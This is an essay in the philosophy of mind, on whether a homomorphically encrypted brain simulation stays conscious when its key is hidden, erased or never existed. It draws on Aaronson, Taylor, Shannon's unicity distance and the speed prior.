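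### A key in another galaxy

In his 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson asked whether an encrypted simulation of your brain would be "silently producing your consciousness" if the only copy of the decryption key were hidden in another galaxy and the computation looked meaningless to everyone in ours. He credited the thought experiment to his former student Andy Drucker. In a forum discussion of the talk, *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the key is lost rather than hidden. Wolpert raises a similar possibility for a universe that simulates itself, where only someone with the key could understand the simulation.

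Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* describes a thought experiment by the physicist Daniel Gottesman about what life under encryption might be like. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key, but not the secret key. She uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the upload with the public key, and has the computer simulate her reading the emails. If the encrypted Alice has experiences, she reads the emails as ordinary text. But she can't feasibly report what they say to anyone outside, because that would break the encryption. Running the computation backwards would bring her out of the encryption, but she would forget what she had read.

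*Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, a mailing-list post, asks how an encrypted mind could have access to its own mental states without knowing the key. The mind doesn't need the key, because its parts affect one another through their encrypted values. The computer that added 712 and 410 got the right encrypted answer without decrypting either number. Similarly, we can remember a face without knowing how our neurons encode it.

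### From digital minds to a destroyed key

Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that the encrypted mind is probably conscious even if nobody has the key. She is mainly concerned with what the mind believes, and leaves aside questions such as whether its red looks like ours. Her argument has four main premises:

1. A digital computer running the right program can be conscious.
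2. Encrypting the program makes no difference if the key is nearby.
3. Moving the key away makes no difference.
4. Destroying the key makes no difference.

She also assumes that secure fully homomorphic encryption is physically possible. Her argument that the mind is conscious doesn't depend on this, because a fast way to break the encryption would make the mind easier to find without making it less conscious.

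Taylor gives three reasons to accept that digital minds are possible. If no computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, physical processes would have to do something no algorithm can, which she doubts. If gradually replacing someone's brain with a simulation removed their experience, that experience would have to fade or vanish while they behaved as before, and she finds both hard to believe. And if we knew that computers couldn't be conscious, we would know that we weren't living in a simulation, which she thinks it would be presumptuous to claim.

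The first reason supports only the claim that a computer could behave like a person. The second is weakened because Mallah accepts that experience might fade unnoticed. The third won't persuade anyone who already has an argument against digital minds, because that argument would also be a reason to think we aren't simulated.

Searle and Penrose would reject the argument at this point, and Aaronson might too. He explored the idea that a conscious system must irreversibly amplify microscopic fluctuations into lasting records, though he said he didn't know whether it was correct. He suggested that an encrypted brain might not meet this condition, because the fluctuations wouldn't be encrypted and would leak information. But on this view an unencrypted brain simulation on an ordinary digital computer wouldn't be conscious either, so the objection isn't specific to encryption.

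**Encryption with the key nearby.** Taylor compares encryption to a virtual machine, a program that imitates one computer on another. She imagines a company that encrypts its simulated workers so that they work without experiencing it. The company then decrypts the results, which might include papers about consciousness. She thinks it implausible that adding a layer of encryption would let the company get all this with no consciousness involved.

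She is arguing against functionalists who accept a simulated mind but reject an encrypted one, and the toy scheme gives them little to object to. Each simulated bit has its own encrypted number in its own part of memory, and the bits are connected as before. Adding 1 to an encrypted bit flips it, and the rest of the simulated brain responds as it should. The scheme therefore meets Chalmers's requirement of separate parts and passes the kind of test that Kanai and Ma propose. Bootstrapping involves many operations with no counterpart in the brain, but an ordinary computer also takes many steps to update one neuron.

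The opponent has a better case against the faster schemes. When a computer packs 16,384 values into one encrypted object, thousands of simulated neurons may share the same region of memory. A functionalist who requires each neuron to have its own region could then reject the fast scheme while accepting the toy one, though Chalmers himself wondered whether that requirement was too strict.

**Moving the key.** Taylor imagines moving the key a centimetre at a time until it is a light-year away. Anyone who denies that the mind stays conscious must say either that moving the key one centimetre can end its consciousness or that it fades with distance, though the machine behaves the same throughout. An argument from small steps proves little by itself, since Moravec used one to get from a program to a giant lookup table. The stronger reason to think the mind stays conscious is that the running machine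 never uses the secret key, only an encrypted copy of it. Anyone who later used the key to decrypt the memory would find the same record of thoughts wherever the key had been.

**Destroying the key.** Taylor argues that destroying the key once it is a light-year away can't immediately affect the mind, because no influence travels faster than light. If someone later guessed the key, it would also be odd to say that consciousness had stopped and then resumed.

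Some facts about a person can change because of a distant event, without any signal reaching her. A woman becomes a widow the moment her husband dies, however far away he is. Taylor's argument works only if consciousness doesn't depend on distant events in this way. That seems reasonable, because a woman can be a widow without knowing it, whereas the encrypted person would go on believing she was in pain whether or not the key still existed.

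A reader in the forum discussion illustrates the point with an imagined office where each worker wears the key to an encrypted assistant. Two assistants with the same design are working out whether they are conscious. One produces a convincing proof that it is. The other's key gets wet and stops working, so the worker wearing it sees only gibberish and wants to shut the assistant down. The reader concludes that the second assistant has lost only its ability to prove that it is conscious.

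Destroying the secret key also doesn't change how the encrypted numbers relate to *p*. The public key still consists of near-multiples of *p*, so someone with unlimited computing power could recover *p* from the machine.

Someone who weights minds by the length of their decoding could still say that destroying the key reduces the mind's weight. Kosoy went further in a comment on Aaronson's post, arguing that Alice would experience nothing under encryption. Alice's thoughts affect the encrypted data, but Kosoy's theory relies on Alice's own model of how programs affect the physical world. Without the key, Alice can't predict which data would go with which thought. Kosoy allowed that Alice might have experiences if she knew the key or could find it by brute force.

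This may be a sensible rule for Alice when she decides what to expect. It is less convincing as an account of what the machine contains, because someone with the key could predict the data and would reach a different conclusion about the same machine.

### Why the encrypted machine is not like the rock

Gentry had to exclude a form of cheating that closely resembles Putnam's rock. The computer could attach the program to the encrypted data and send both back, leaving the owner to decrypt the data and run the program herself. Gentry therefore requires that decrypting a result take no more work than decrypting the original data, however long the computation. Aaronson applies a similar test to the waterfall, checking whether the decoding performs the computation.

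| | Rock | Ordinary computer | Encrypted computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the decoding contains | The person's history, or a program that regenerates it | Memory layout and file formats | Memory layout, file formats and the key |
| Work needed to decode one moment | Grows with the length of the run | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Finding the decoding from the machine | Requires simulating the person separately | May be hard, but encryption doesn't prevent it | No known feasible method |

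The encrypted machine differs from an ordinary computer mainly in the last row. Its decoding is short and quick to use but very hard to find. A functionalist who attributed a mind to the ordinary computer but not to the encrypted one for this reason would have to say that a mind exists only if someone could feasibly find it.

A wrong key doesn't generally reveal another mind. With a key of 97 instead of 101, the numbers 712 and 410 leave remainders of 33 and 22, so they still decrypt to 1 and 0. But their product leaves 47, which decrypts to 1, and 1 AND 0 should be 0, so the decoding fails after one multiplication. With keys of 16,384 bits and noise of 128 bits, an unrelated key has about one chance in 2^16,256 of leaving a small enough remainder for even one encrypted bit. Someone who tried every key could therefore recognise the right one.

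Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, construct a case with two right keys. They use the keys 3 and 5 and leave out the random noise, although the scheme is insecure without it. The number 10 then decrypts to 1 with the key 3 and to 0 with the key 5, and 6 gives the opposite results. The number 15 decrypts to 0 with both keys, and 16 decrypts to 1 with both. By choosing among these four numbers, they can encode any two messages of equal length in one list.

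They then imagine running an encrypted simulation of a person on such a list. Decrypted with one key, the simulation is of the person hearing someone ask for their name, and with the other, it is of the person watching a cat play with yarn. They argue that one run can't be two different experiences, so a system can have the right behaviour without having the right experience.

But each number on the list carries two bits, one for each key. The machine therefore carries out two runs of the same program at once, like a circuit of Shagrir's S gates, and two simulated people can have different experiences without contradiction. Wegloop and Vach object that almost any physical process would then have many experiences. In a shaking box of sand, for example, someone could pick out grains whose positions match a simulation's input at the start and its output at the end. However, she would already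 have to know the output to pick the grains, as with the rock, whereas she needs only the two inputs to make the list for the keys 3 and 5, and the machine computes both outputs.

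## What the starting state and the past reveal

To set up an encrypted simulation, a program computes a key from random numbers and keeps it in ordinary memory while encrypting the brain scan. An outsider who knew the machine's whole past could read the key from that memory. She might not need it, because the unencrypted scan was in memory too. If the simulation takes no input, she could load the scan into an ordinary computer and run it for as many steps as the encrypted machine has taken.

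How much she can learn from the initial conditions depends on when the simulation counts as having started. The starting state includes the scan if the simulation started just before encryption, but only encrypted numbers if it started just after. From those numbers and the dynamics, she can work out every later state of the machine, but only in encrypted form.

She can't feasibly check a guess either. If she suspects whose scan it is and encrypts her own copy of that person's scan with the public key, she gets different numbers, because each bit has a vast number of encryptions. To confirm her guess this way, she would need the random numbers the original program used, and those are also in the past.

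Taylor accepts that the whole history of the universe might reveal the key. But an observer could use that history only if something had saved it, and an observer inside the universe can examine only what exists now.

### Where an erased key goes

Aaronson imagined the only copy of the key in another galaxy, where someone could still fetch it. Under the known microscopic laws, leaving aside quantum measurement, even erasing the key would not destroy the information in it. These laws are reversible, which means that two different states never lead to the same later state. If a memory ends up blank whichever key it held, the difference between the keys must have moved outside the memory.

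The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. For a 128-bit key, the minimum is roughly the energy of one photon of green light, and real computers release far more. The erased key survives as slight differences in the motion of the surrounding molecules and in the infrared light leaving the room.

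Someone who knew the exact state of all those molecules and all that light could run the laws backwards until the key reappeared. If a quantum computer can simulate physics efficiently, as many physicists think, it can simulate physics in reverse just as efficiently. The work grows with the volume that the traces have reached. A year after the erasure, some of the light could be a light year away, and after ten years the volume would be a thousand times larger. The work therefore grows polynomially with time, which makes the method feasible in the technical sense, although nobody could carry it out.

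It also requires exact knowledge, because air molecules collide billions of times a second and each collision magnifies any measurement error. If quantum measurements make states collapse at random, the laws aren't fully reversible and the key may really be gone. On the many-worlds interpretation, nothing collapses, but the state to be reversed includes branches that nobody in ours can observe.

A reader of Taylor's essay raised reversibility as an objection to her claim that complete knowledge of the present wouldn't reveal the mind in feasible time. She replied that someone could erase the key far away, and that the heat from erasing it could spread out or even fall into a black hole. She added that a mind shouldn't depend on such distant traces anyway. Her reply works for a description of the machine and its neighbourhood, but not for an exact description of the whole universe if the laws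 are reversible and a quantum computer can simulate them.

A local description can also be too small. We can split any bit *m* into two random-looking bits, *a* and *b*, whose exclusive-or is *m*. If one computer holds every *a* and another holds every *b*, each contains only random bits, and even unlimited computing can't recover the simulated person from one of them. Each computer can handle exclusive-or on its own half of the data. But to compute AND, they need

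(a₁ xor b₁) and (a₂ xor b₂),

which expands into four products, two of which combine a bit from each computer. The computers must therefore exchange messages throughout the simulation. An outsider who described only one of them would have left out half of a single system.

### How many false keys survive

An outsider who has only the encrypted machine can try every key, but she needs a way to recognise the right one. Claude Shannon worked out in 1949 how much encrypted text is needed to identify it.

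Suppose the key has *H* bits, so there are 2^*H* possible keys, and the message has *n* letters. A letter chosen freely from an alphabet of 26 carries about 4.7 bits of information. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1.5. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is the *redundancy*, *D*. Only about one string of *n* letters in 2^(*nD*) is meaningful English. If a wrong key turns the encrypted message into a random string, the number of wrong keys that produce something meaningful is about

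2^H × 2^(−nD) = 2^(H − nD).

For a 128-bit key, this number falls very quickly as the message gets longer.

| Letters in the message | Expected number of false keys |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8 × 10^28 |
| 20 | 2 × 10^19 |
| 30 | 4 billion |
| 40 | 1 |
| 50 | 1 in 4 billion |

The turning point comes at *H*/*D* letters, which is 40 here. Hellman (1977), in *An Extension of the Shannon Theory Approach to Cryptography*, compared this formula with experience of substitution ciphers, which replace each letter of the alphabet with another. There are 26! possible substitutions, equivalent to an 88.4-bit key, so the turning point should be about 28 letters. The codebreaker Friedman had reported that people could readily solve practically any such message of 25 letters or more.

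The formula doesn't measure how long the search takes. At a trillion keys a second, trying all 2^128 would take about 10^19 years.

Shannon also used the turning point to judge disputed solutions, such as the hidden messages that enthusiasts claimed to find in Shakespeare's plays as proof that Francis Bacon wrote the plays. A solution is trustworthy if the text is much longer than the turning point. If the text is about that length or shorter, the solver may have read the message into it. Putnam's rock fails the same test because a table labeling each of the rock's states is at least as long as the history it is supposed to reveal.

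A false key doesn't always give a false message. In the toy scheme from the previous section, suppose the secret number is 105. Dividing the encrypted number 740 by 105 leaves a remainder of 5, so it decrypts to 1. Dividing by 35 also leaves 5, because 35 is a factor of 105, so someone who found 35 instead would still decrypt the bit correctly. Hellman counts false keys because they are easier to count, but false messages matter more. Similarly, an outsider doesn't need to choose between two keys that reveal the same thoughts.

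### Redundancy in a simulation

Each state of a simulation determines the next, and this can provide far more redundancy than English has. Suppose someone uses an ordinary cipher with a 128-bit key to encrypt two successive snapshots of a simulation with 1,000 bits of memory. Decrypting them with a wrong key produces random bits, and the chance that the second snapshot follows from the first is one in 2^1,000. If the outsider knows the simulation's rule, she can expect about 2^(128 − 1,000) = 2^−872 wrong keys to fit it, so one step is enough to identify the right key.

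The same test is much weaker under fully homomorphic encryption. Hellman proves that Shannon's number is roughly the fewest false keys a cipher of the usual kind can leave on average, but some ciphers leave many more because they are matched to the language. For example, if a language writes every letter three times, a message might begin KKKAAATTT, and a substitution cipher could turn this into PPPDDDRRR. Decrypting that with any wrong key also gives tripled letters, so the language's redundancy doesn't help the codebreaker.

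Homomorphic encryption matches logic circuits in a similar way. In Wegloop and Vach's example, the number 10 decrypts to 1 with the key 3 and to 0 with the key 5, while 16 decrypts to 1 with both. Their product, 160, decrypts to 1 with the key 3 and to 0 with the key 5, so both keys give the right answer for AND. If a key gives valid bits for the starting state and the noise stays small, the later states will follow the rule automatically, so watching the simulation run gives no further information.

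The redundancy has to come from the starting state and the noise. Of the 2^16,384 possible keys of the length Gentry suggests, only about one in 2^16,256 leaves a small enough remainder for a given encrypted bit, so about 2^128 false keys should fit one bit. The expected number that fit two is

2^(16,384 − 2 × 16,256) = 2^−16,128.

Two encrypted bits are therefore enough, in principle, to single out the key.

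The public key supplies many more ciphertexts, and the outsider knows they should all decrypt to 0. The evaluation key provides another check. It contains an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the right key must decrypt that copy to a description of itself.

Public-key cryptography commonly leaves such evidence in the open. Diffie and Hellman's *New Directions in Cryptography* describes how two people can agree on a key by sending messages that anyone can overhear. It requires only that working out the key from those messages be computationally infeasible, so an eavesdropper with unlimited computing could still find the key by testing every possibility.

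Another reader of Taylor's essay suggested a different use for the public key: an observer could encrypt a copy of herself with it and have the copy examine the simulated mind from inside the encryption. Like Gottesman's Alice, the copy might understand what she found, but she couldn't feasibly report it to anyone outside. The reader later doubted that the plan would work for every encryption scheme, because an observer with only the evaluation key might not be able to derive a public key from it.

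### A key as long as the message

Trying every key can't identify a message if the key is as long as the message. For example, suppose the encrypted word is KTQWD, and each letter of a five-letter key sets how far to shift the corresponding letter of the message, with A meaning no shift, B one place, and so on.

| Encrypted word | Key | Message |
|---|---|---|
| KTQWD | KNCJF | AGONY |
| KTQWD | JIIEL | BLISS |

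For every other five-letter word, there is also a key that produces it. If the sender chooses the key at random and uses it only once, the codebreaker can learn only the message's length from the encrypted text. In Shannon's formula, *H* is now 4.7*n*, so about 2^(4.7*n* − 3.2*n*) = 2^(1.5*n*) keys produce something meaningful, one for each meaningful message of *n* letters. A longer message doesn't help the codebreaker, because each new letter comes with a new letter of key.

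A key of this kind does the same job as Moravec's lookup table. To read BLISS in KTQWD, someone has to start with BLISS and work out which key produces it. A reader asked Taylor whether any string of bits would contain every possible mind if minds could be encrypted. It would if keys could be as long as the string. But 128-bit keys can turn a given string into at most 2^128 others, and if the string is long enough to describe a brain, almost all of them will be noise.

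An encrypted word still differs from the clock in Moravec's example, because somebody in the past encrypted one particular word, while no event in the clock's past singles out one of its stories. But one person could encrypt AGONY and another BLISS, and both could end up with the same text on paper. If only the paper remains, nobody can tell from it which word was encrypted.

Encryption like this can hide a recording of a mind, but a sealed computer can't run a mind encrypted this way. The computer would have to turn two encrypted bits into an encryption of their AND, and it can't do this without help from someone who has the key. The two computers that share a simulation have the same problem, since the bits on each one act as the key to the bits on the other.

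Compression can create a similar ambiguity even with a short key. Hellman points out that a perfectly compressed message has no redundancy, so decrypting it with any key gives a possible message, however long the message is. Suppose someone compressed a brain scan so well that every string of the same length would unpack into a possible brain. If they then encrypted the scan with an ordinary 128-bit cipher, trying every key could produce up to 2^128 possible people. Only the past, or some other record of the person, could show which one was scanned. Perfect compression is unattainable in practice, however, and any structure left in the scan would help the outsider.

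### Building a second reading

Wegloop and Vach chose each number on their list to work with both of their keys. A second message would almost never appear by accident. Suppose someone encrypts 100 bits with only the key 3, by adding each bit to a random multiple of 3. Each of these numbers has a two in five chance of leaving a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5, so the chance that all 100 give valid bits with the key 5 is (2/5)^100, or about one in 6 × 10^39. Even if they all did, the bits would almost certainly be meaningless.

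The keys don't need to be special, because the Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that, for any two keys with no common factor, some number leaves any chosen pair of remainders. For example, 7,378 leaves 5 when divided by 101 and 6 when divided by 97, so it decrypts to 1 with the key 101 and to 0 with the key 97. Wegloop and Vach leave out the noise, but these remainders include it, so the construction doesn't depend on that omission. However, whoever makes the list must know both keys and both messages and choose every number to fit them.

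Each reading also takes up space. With the sizes Gentry suggests, one encrypted number could hold about two million separate readings, but someone would have to put each one in.

Shannon's result also weakens Wegloop and Vach's objection that almost any physical process would then have many experiences, because short keys almost never reveal a second person by chance. In their machine, an outsider who tried every key would find both people, and more computing wouldn't rule out either one.

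A reader asked Taylor about a second key that reveals only a minimally conscious state, whose output is a "noisy grunt" of dissatisfaction. She replied that a mind would need to represent a world to count, and that almost all short keys would decrypt to gibberish. That is a good answer for anything as complicated as a person, but if 50 bits of structure were enough for a mind, about 2^78 (3 × 10^23) false keys to an ordinary 128-bit cipher would reveal one. Theories that require less structure therefore allow a search to find more false minds. Under homomorphic encryption, the noise in the ciphertext would still rule out nearly all of them.

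### A simulation that never had a key

Taylor also considers an encrypted simulation whose starting state arose by chance. Nobody made a key, but the numbers in the simulation's memory happen to be near-multiples of one large odd number. Neither looking through the past nor running physics backwards would reveal that number. A search could still find it, because the numbers in memory determine it just as they would if someone had chosen it.

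Taylor uses the accidental simulation to support the premise that present experience can't depend directly on the distant past. On her view, the distant past can affect a mind only through what it has left in the recent past and the present. Any other effect would make no difference to what the person said or did. The accidental simulation could be in the same state as one encrypted deliberately, and both would behave the same way from then on. If her premise is right, they have the same experiences, so an encrypted simulation doesn't need a key in its past to be conscious.

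One reader objected that such improbable states shouldn't guide our judgement, comparing them with a world in which Harry Potter's magic works by coincidence every time he tries it. The chance that 1,000 random numbers of the right length would all be near-multiples of a single key is about one in 2^16,239,616, a number with 4.9 million digits. A brain would need far more than 1,000 encrypted bits.

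Taylor agreed that the case was "somewhat suspect" but said it only supports her premise. She would keep the premise anyway, because without it people could know about the distant past in ways that the recent past doesn't explain. Her reply is reasonable, since we can't infer from the odds against such a machine existing whether it would be conscious.

In a more ordinary case, a technician copies the memory of an encrypted simulation onto a new computer. The technician has never seen the secret key, and the new computer has never held it. It would be strange to say that the original was conscious and the copy wasn't. This only partly tests Taylor's premise, because making the key is still one of the causes of the copy's state.

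The premise is harder to defend for beliefs than for sensations, and Taylor's argument is mainly about beliefs. Many philosophers think that what a thought is about depends partly on its history. A woman's memories of Paris are about Paris because she has been there. A simulated woman who arose by chance could picture the same river and tower, but nothing would connect her picture to the city. If these philosophers are right, two machines in the same state could simulate minds with different beliefs. An outsider who found the key might learn that the simulated woman was in pain, but would have to examine the past to learn whether the woman was thinking about Paris.

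## What follows if the physics fixes a mind that cannot feasibly be found

Suppose a woman lives in an encrypted simulation and someone has destroyed the key. She knows whether she is in pain, but nobody outside can feasibly find out. Taylor, posting as jessicata, first argues that such a mind is probably conscious and doesn't depend on the distant past. She then asks what kind of world could contain it, and thinks cases like this give us reason to doubt that physics describes everything.

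### Three maps

Taylor starts with three sets. *P* contains every possible physical state of the universe, *M* every possible collection of minds with their beliefs, and *R* every possible state of reality. Reality may include things that physics leaves out. If our universe is a simulation, for example, physicists inside it might never be able to detect the outside computer that runs it. That computer would be part of a state in *R* but not of a state in *P*. For a strict physicalist, *R* and *P* are the same.

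Two of her maps start from reality: *f* gives the physical state that goes with each state of reality, and *g* gives the minds. The third, *h*, goes straight from physics to minds. For every state of reality *r*,

h(f(r)) = g(r).

Here is a small example with three states of reality.

| State of reality | Physics (*f*) | Minds (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's universe is not a simulation | p1 | Ann believes it is raining |
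| Ann's universe is a simulation | p1 | Ann believes it is raining |
| Ann's universe is not a simulation | p2 | Ann believes it is dry |

Here *h* maps p1 to the belief in rain and p2 to the belief in dry weather. If a ghost outside physics could change Ann's belief in the second row, p1 would correspond to two different beliefs and there would be no map *h*. So *h* exists only if the mental supervenes on the physical, which Taylor assumes.

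We can't infer from the existence of *h* how long it takes to compute. Taylor counts a computation as feasible for physics if a quantum computer could do it in polynomial time, since on standard theories no physical process can efficiently compute more than that.

Gottesman's story of Alice, who reads encrypted emails inside an encrypted simulation, shows why *h* can't be feasible by this standard. If *h* could be computed quickly, a codebreaker could take any encrypted email, run an encrypted Alice until she had read it, and record the physical state of the computer. Applying *h* to that state would give Alice's beliefs, including her belief about what the email says, so the codebreaker would have broken the encryption in polynomial time. Therefore, if secure homomorphic encryption is possible and encrypted minds have beliefs, *h* can't be computed quickly.

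Running the laws of physics backwards to recover an erased key doesn't get round this. That might work in a universe where someone made and erased a key, but *h* has to give the right answer for every possible physical state. The codebreaker can describe a computer whose surroundings carry no trace of the secret key. If Taylor is right that minds don't depend on the distant past, *h* must give Alice's beliefs for that state too.

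### Three ways out

Taylor then asks whether *g*, the map from reality to minds, is any easier to compute. Reality might allow more computation than physics does, because a larger world could have better computers than ours. That leaves three possibilities.

| Option | Can physical computing find the minds from reality? | Can reality's own computing find them? |
|---|---|---|
| Mind exceeds reality | No | No |
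| Reality computes more powerfully than physics | No | Yes |
| Reality holds more information than physics | Yes | Yes |

On the first option, even someone who knew everything about reality and could use all its computing power couldn't feasibly discover what the encrypted woman is experiencing. Taylor says the woman's experiences would be "potentially real", like mathematical facts that are too hard to work out. Getting from reality to her experience seems to require an enormous search, and there is nowhere for that search to take place. Taylor finds this unsatisfactory because we believe in an external reality partly to explain what we experience, but doesn't find it clearly wrong.

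Taylor supports the second option with Conway's Game of Life. Creatures in a Life universe might protect their messages with RSA, a widely used cipher that a large quantum computer could break. If we simulated their universe, we could read messages they could not feasibly decipher. Similarly, a mind that we can't read might be easy to read from a larger world. This leaves unexplained why we find ourselves in a universe limited to quantum computing if reality can support something stronger. The problem could also recur in the larger world if it has encryption that its own computers can't feasibly break, though she notes that this might not happen if something like P = NP holds there.

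The third option adds information instead of computing power. Physicists tend to leave out large-scale facts that follow from small-scale ones, which loses nothing if computing is unlimited, but with limited computing they may be unable to recover those facts. Taylor suggests that reality might contain them anyway, in something like a map with several levels of detail. She takes inspiration from HashLife, which stores results for large squares of the grid as well as small ones. Reality might also contain a record of the past, including the moment when someone made the key. That record wouldn't help with a simulation whose starting state arose by chance, so in that case the large-scale facts would have to be part of reality. The drawback of this option is that it adds a layer of facts beyond physics, which Taylor posits only because they would be hard to compute.

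Taylor isn't sure which option is right. She finds the first the least intuitive and thinks the second has the fewest conceptual problems. She calls the third "fun to imagine" and says in a later comment that it is reasonably likely. She cautiously accepts that either the second or the third is true, and both imply that strict physicalism is false.

That conclusion depends on rejecting the first option, which is the only one open to a physicalist who thinks *R* and *P* are the same. The commenter J Bostock found this option the most intuitive of the three, and saw no reason why something that knew the physical state of a brain should be able to compute the brain's contents efficiently. Another reader added that an observer with limited computing power will miss whatever takes a hard computation to find, however much she knows.

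### Hard to compute or missing from physics

Taylor describes the result about *h* as mind exceeding physics "epistemically". One reader thought this went too far and gave the example of a rainbow. The exact state of the air and the light fixes how the rainbow looks to an observer, and she knows how it looks just by looking. Working out that appearance from the positions of all the particles might be infeasible, even for a being that knew them all, but nobody concludes from this that rainbows exceed physics. The reader argued that if Taylor's inference were sound, weather, economies and living things would exceed physics too.

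Taylor replied that nobody has shown these computations to be hard in the way that breaking encryption is. We may be unable to predict where a turbulent river will flow next, but we can easily identify its present eddies from how the water is moving now. A cell-level scan of a small animal would be difficult to interpret, but it isn't clear that the time needed would grow faster than any polynomial. She said that if rainbows did turn out to be that hard, she would apply her three options to them as well.

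Her reply works against the rainbow example. We can find out what light reaches the observer by looking only at the light at the observer's eye, and the work of simulating her visual system from there grows reasonably with its size. We don't yet know how to read an appearance off the result, but that doesn't prove it is hard to do. The same answer applies to a reader's claim that brains are already encrypted because we don't understand how they work.

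Bostock wondered whether encryption adds much difficulty, since it only maps one set of states to another. An observer who can find an ordinary mind by building a causal model of the machine might be able to find an encrypted one the same way. She could model the logic gates, but she still wouldn't know what they were computing. With an ordinary simulation, she could also study the simulated surroundings and compare what reaches the person's senses with what the person does, but encryption scrambles the surroundings along with the brain.

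The reader's point doesn't depend on the rainbow. Suppose someone writes down two large prime numbers, encrypts the file and destroys the secret key. The encrypted file and the public key still determine the primes, but nobody can feasibly recover them. We wouldn't normally say that the primes are beyond the physics of the disk. Taylor accepts that facts about any encrypted computation are beyond physics in her sense, whether or not it involves a mind. She thinks facts about minds matter more because they are harder to dismiss. Someone could say that the file's contents aren't real at present, but it is much harder to say that about a pain someone is feeling.

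Taylor also agrees that a fact being hard to compute doesn't by itself justify adding something to physics. Chaitin's omega is the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, and no algorithm can compute all its digits. The digit whose position equals the number of atoms in a table is, in a sense, a property of the table. We can't generally compute that digit, but this gives us no reason to add anything to physics. For Taylor, it matters that someone observes the fact in question.

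So the answer depends on what the encrypted woman's access to her own mind involves. She doesn't need to compute *h* or have the key to know that she is in pain, because her thoughts affect one another in encrypted form. An outsider has to find the code before describing those thoughts. That makes the outsider's task harder, but it doesn't mean the woman has access to something that physics leaves out.

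The woman also has no special computing power, because the encrypted computer does the same steps as an ordinary one, only more slowly. Taylor says the woman might know the decryption key, or the solution to a problem that would take everyone else an infeasible amount of time. She could know such a solution if she learned it before the encryption, guessed it, or spent the time needed to find it, but someone in an ordinary room could know it in the same ways.

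In the forum discussion *celene's thoughts on consciousness*, a commenter who claims to have written Taylor's essay says that encrypted consciousness isn't paradoxical, though Taylor had called it that when answering readers of the essay. The commenter thinks it is more important that the mental follow *intelligibly* from the physical, with no unexplained law needed to connect them. For instance, the state of a virtual machine follows intelligibly from the state of the hardware because an engineer can explain how the hardware produces it. If an ordinary simulated mind meets this standard, an encrypted one should too. Anyone with the key could explain how each encrypted number decrypts to a bit and how the bits make up the simulated brain. That explanation would still be correct if the key were destroyed, though it would be very hard to find.

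### Where the computing happens

Taylor has another reason to care about feasibility. One reader pointed out that not everything real can be feasibly computed from reality, because some quantities depend on all possible programs and no program can compute them. Taylor agreed, but said that beliefs are different because somebody has direct access to them. She infers that some process must produce them, and that this process is probably reasonably efficient.

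She bases this on the *speed prior*, a rule for assigning probabilities to observations before seeing any evidence. Schmidhuber (2002) proposed it because weighting data by program length alone can favour data that are extremely hard to compute, which didn't match his intuition about simplicity. Like Levin's measure, the speed prior takes computing time into account. All the data that would take more than about *n* steps to compute by the best method have a total probability of about 1/*n*, so data that need more than 2^128 steps share a probability of about 3 × 10^−39. Schmidhuber assumes that some computational process generates the physical world.

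Taylor compares experience to bitcoin mining, in which computers search for a number that passes a test very few numbers pass. When we see such a number, we assume that a computer somewhere searched for it. If finding the encrypted woman's experiences takes a search of that size, the same reasoning raises the question of where that search happened.

A reader answered that a brain has its own computing power, so requiring further computing to make its experiences real seems unnecessary. This is the better view of the encrypted case. The machine already computes every step of the woman's thought, and the huge search is needed only to find her thoughts from outside. Bitcoin mining is different because the search itself produces the result.

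The woman may still be able to use the speed prior to estimate where she is likely to be. Her experiences could be produced by simulating her directly, or by simulating a universe that contains the encrypted machine and then decrypting its memory. Decryption requires either a program that includes the key or a search for it, and for a 128-bit key, either would make the second explanation about 2^128 times less likely. She should therefore be very confident that she isn't encrypted, even though she is. But the prior is a rule about what to expect, and it gives her no reason to think that anything has to be decrypted for her to exist.

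The rule has odd consequences for physics as well. A reader asked Taylor whether the speed prior predicts that we'll never build a quantum computer so large that simulating it would take more than 99% of the work of simulating us. She said that it doesn't, but that the matter is complicated.

If the machine does the computing, it is still unclear how much of that work could be left to the decryption. In *celene's thoughts on consciousness*, a critic describes a range of cases between ordinary encryption and an arbitrary decoding that supplies everything. In the middle, a machine might compute a rough version of a person's thoughts, and the decoding could fill in the rest. A reply points out that some encryption schemes let us check whether a guessed key is right. Many computers could then decrypt by guessing and checking keys separately, using little memory, which doesn't look like the kind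 of process that produces a mind.

The reply addresses the search for a key but not the possibility that the decoding adds missing thoughts. A better defence is Gentry's rule that decryption must stay equally easy however long the computation runs. In the toy scheme, decrypting a bit takes one division and a check for odd or even, which is too simple a procedure to add anything about a person.

### Looking from inside the encryption

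Nobody outside can feasibly read the woman's mind, but an observer might be able to join her by encrypting a copy of herself under the same key. The computer would feed the woman's encrypted states to the copy. The copy would still have to work out how the simulation stores a brain, but it would not have to break the encryption.

Taylor first objected that the observer would need the key, and could then simply decrypt the woman's memory. The reader who proposed the plan pointed out that the public key is enough, and Taylor agreed that it was an interesting possibility. The remaining doubt, which the reader raised later, is about a machine that has lost its public key and kept only the evaluation key.

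In the toy scheme, the observer can enter her copy's bits unencrypted even if the public key is lost, because the plain numbers 0 and 1 decrypt to themselves with any of the scheme's keys. The computer can combine these bits with the woman's encrypted ones, just as it can flip an encrypted bit by adding 1. Anyone could read the copy's initial state, but whatever the copy learned from the woman would be encrypted.

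The evaluation key matters because neither the woman nor the copy could go on thinking for long without it. The reader suggested that without the key, her later states might exist only in the sense that mathematical objects do. So in a scheme like this one, anyone who can keep the simulation running can also send in an observer.

The reader hoped to extend the idea to a whole universe of encrypted minds by nesting layers of encryption, one for each mind. If the minds have different keys, the work grows exponentially with the number of minds. For example, if each layer multiplied the work by a thousand, ten minds would require 10^30 times as much work as an unencrypted observer.

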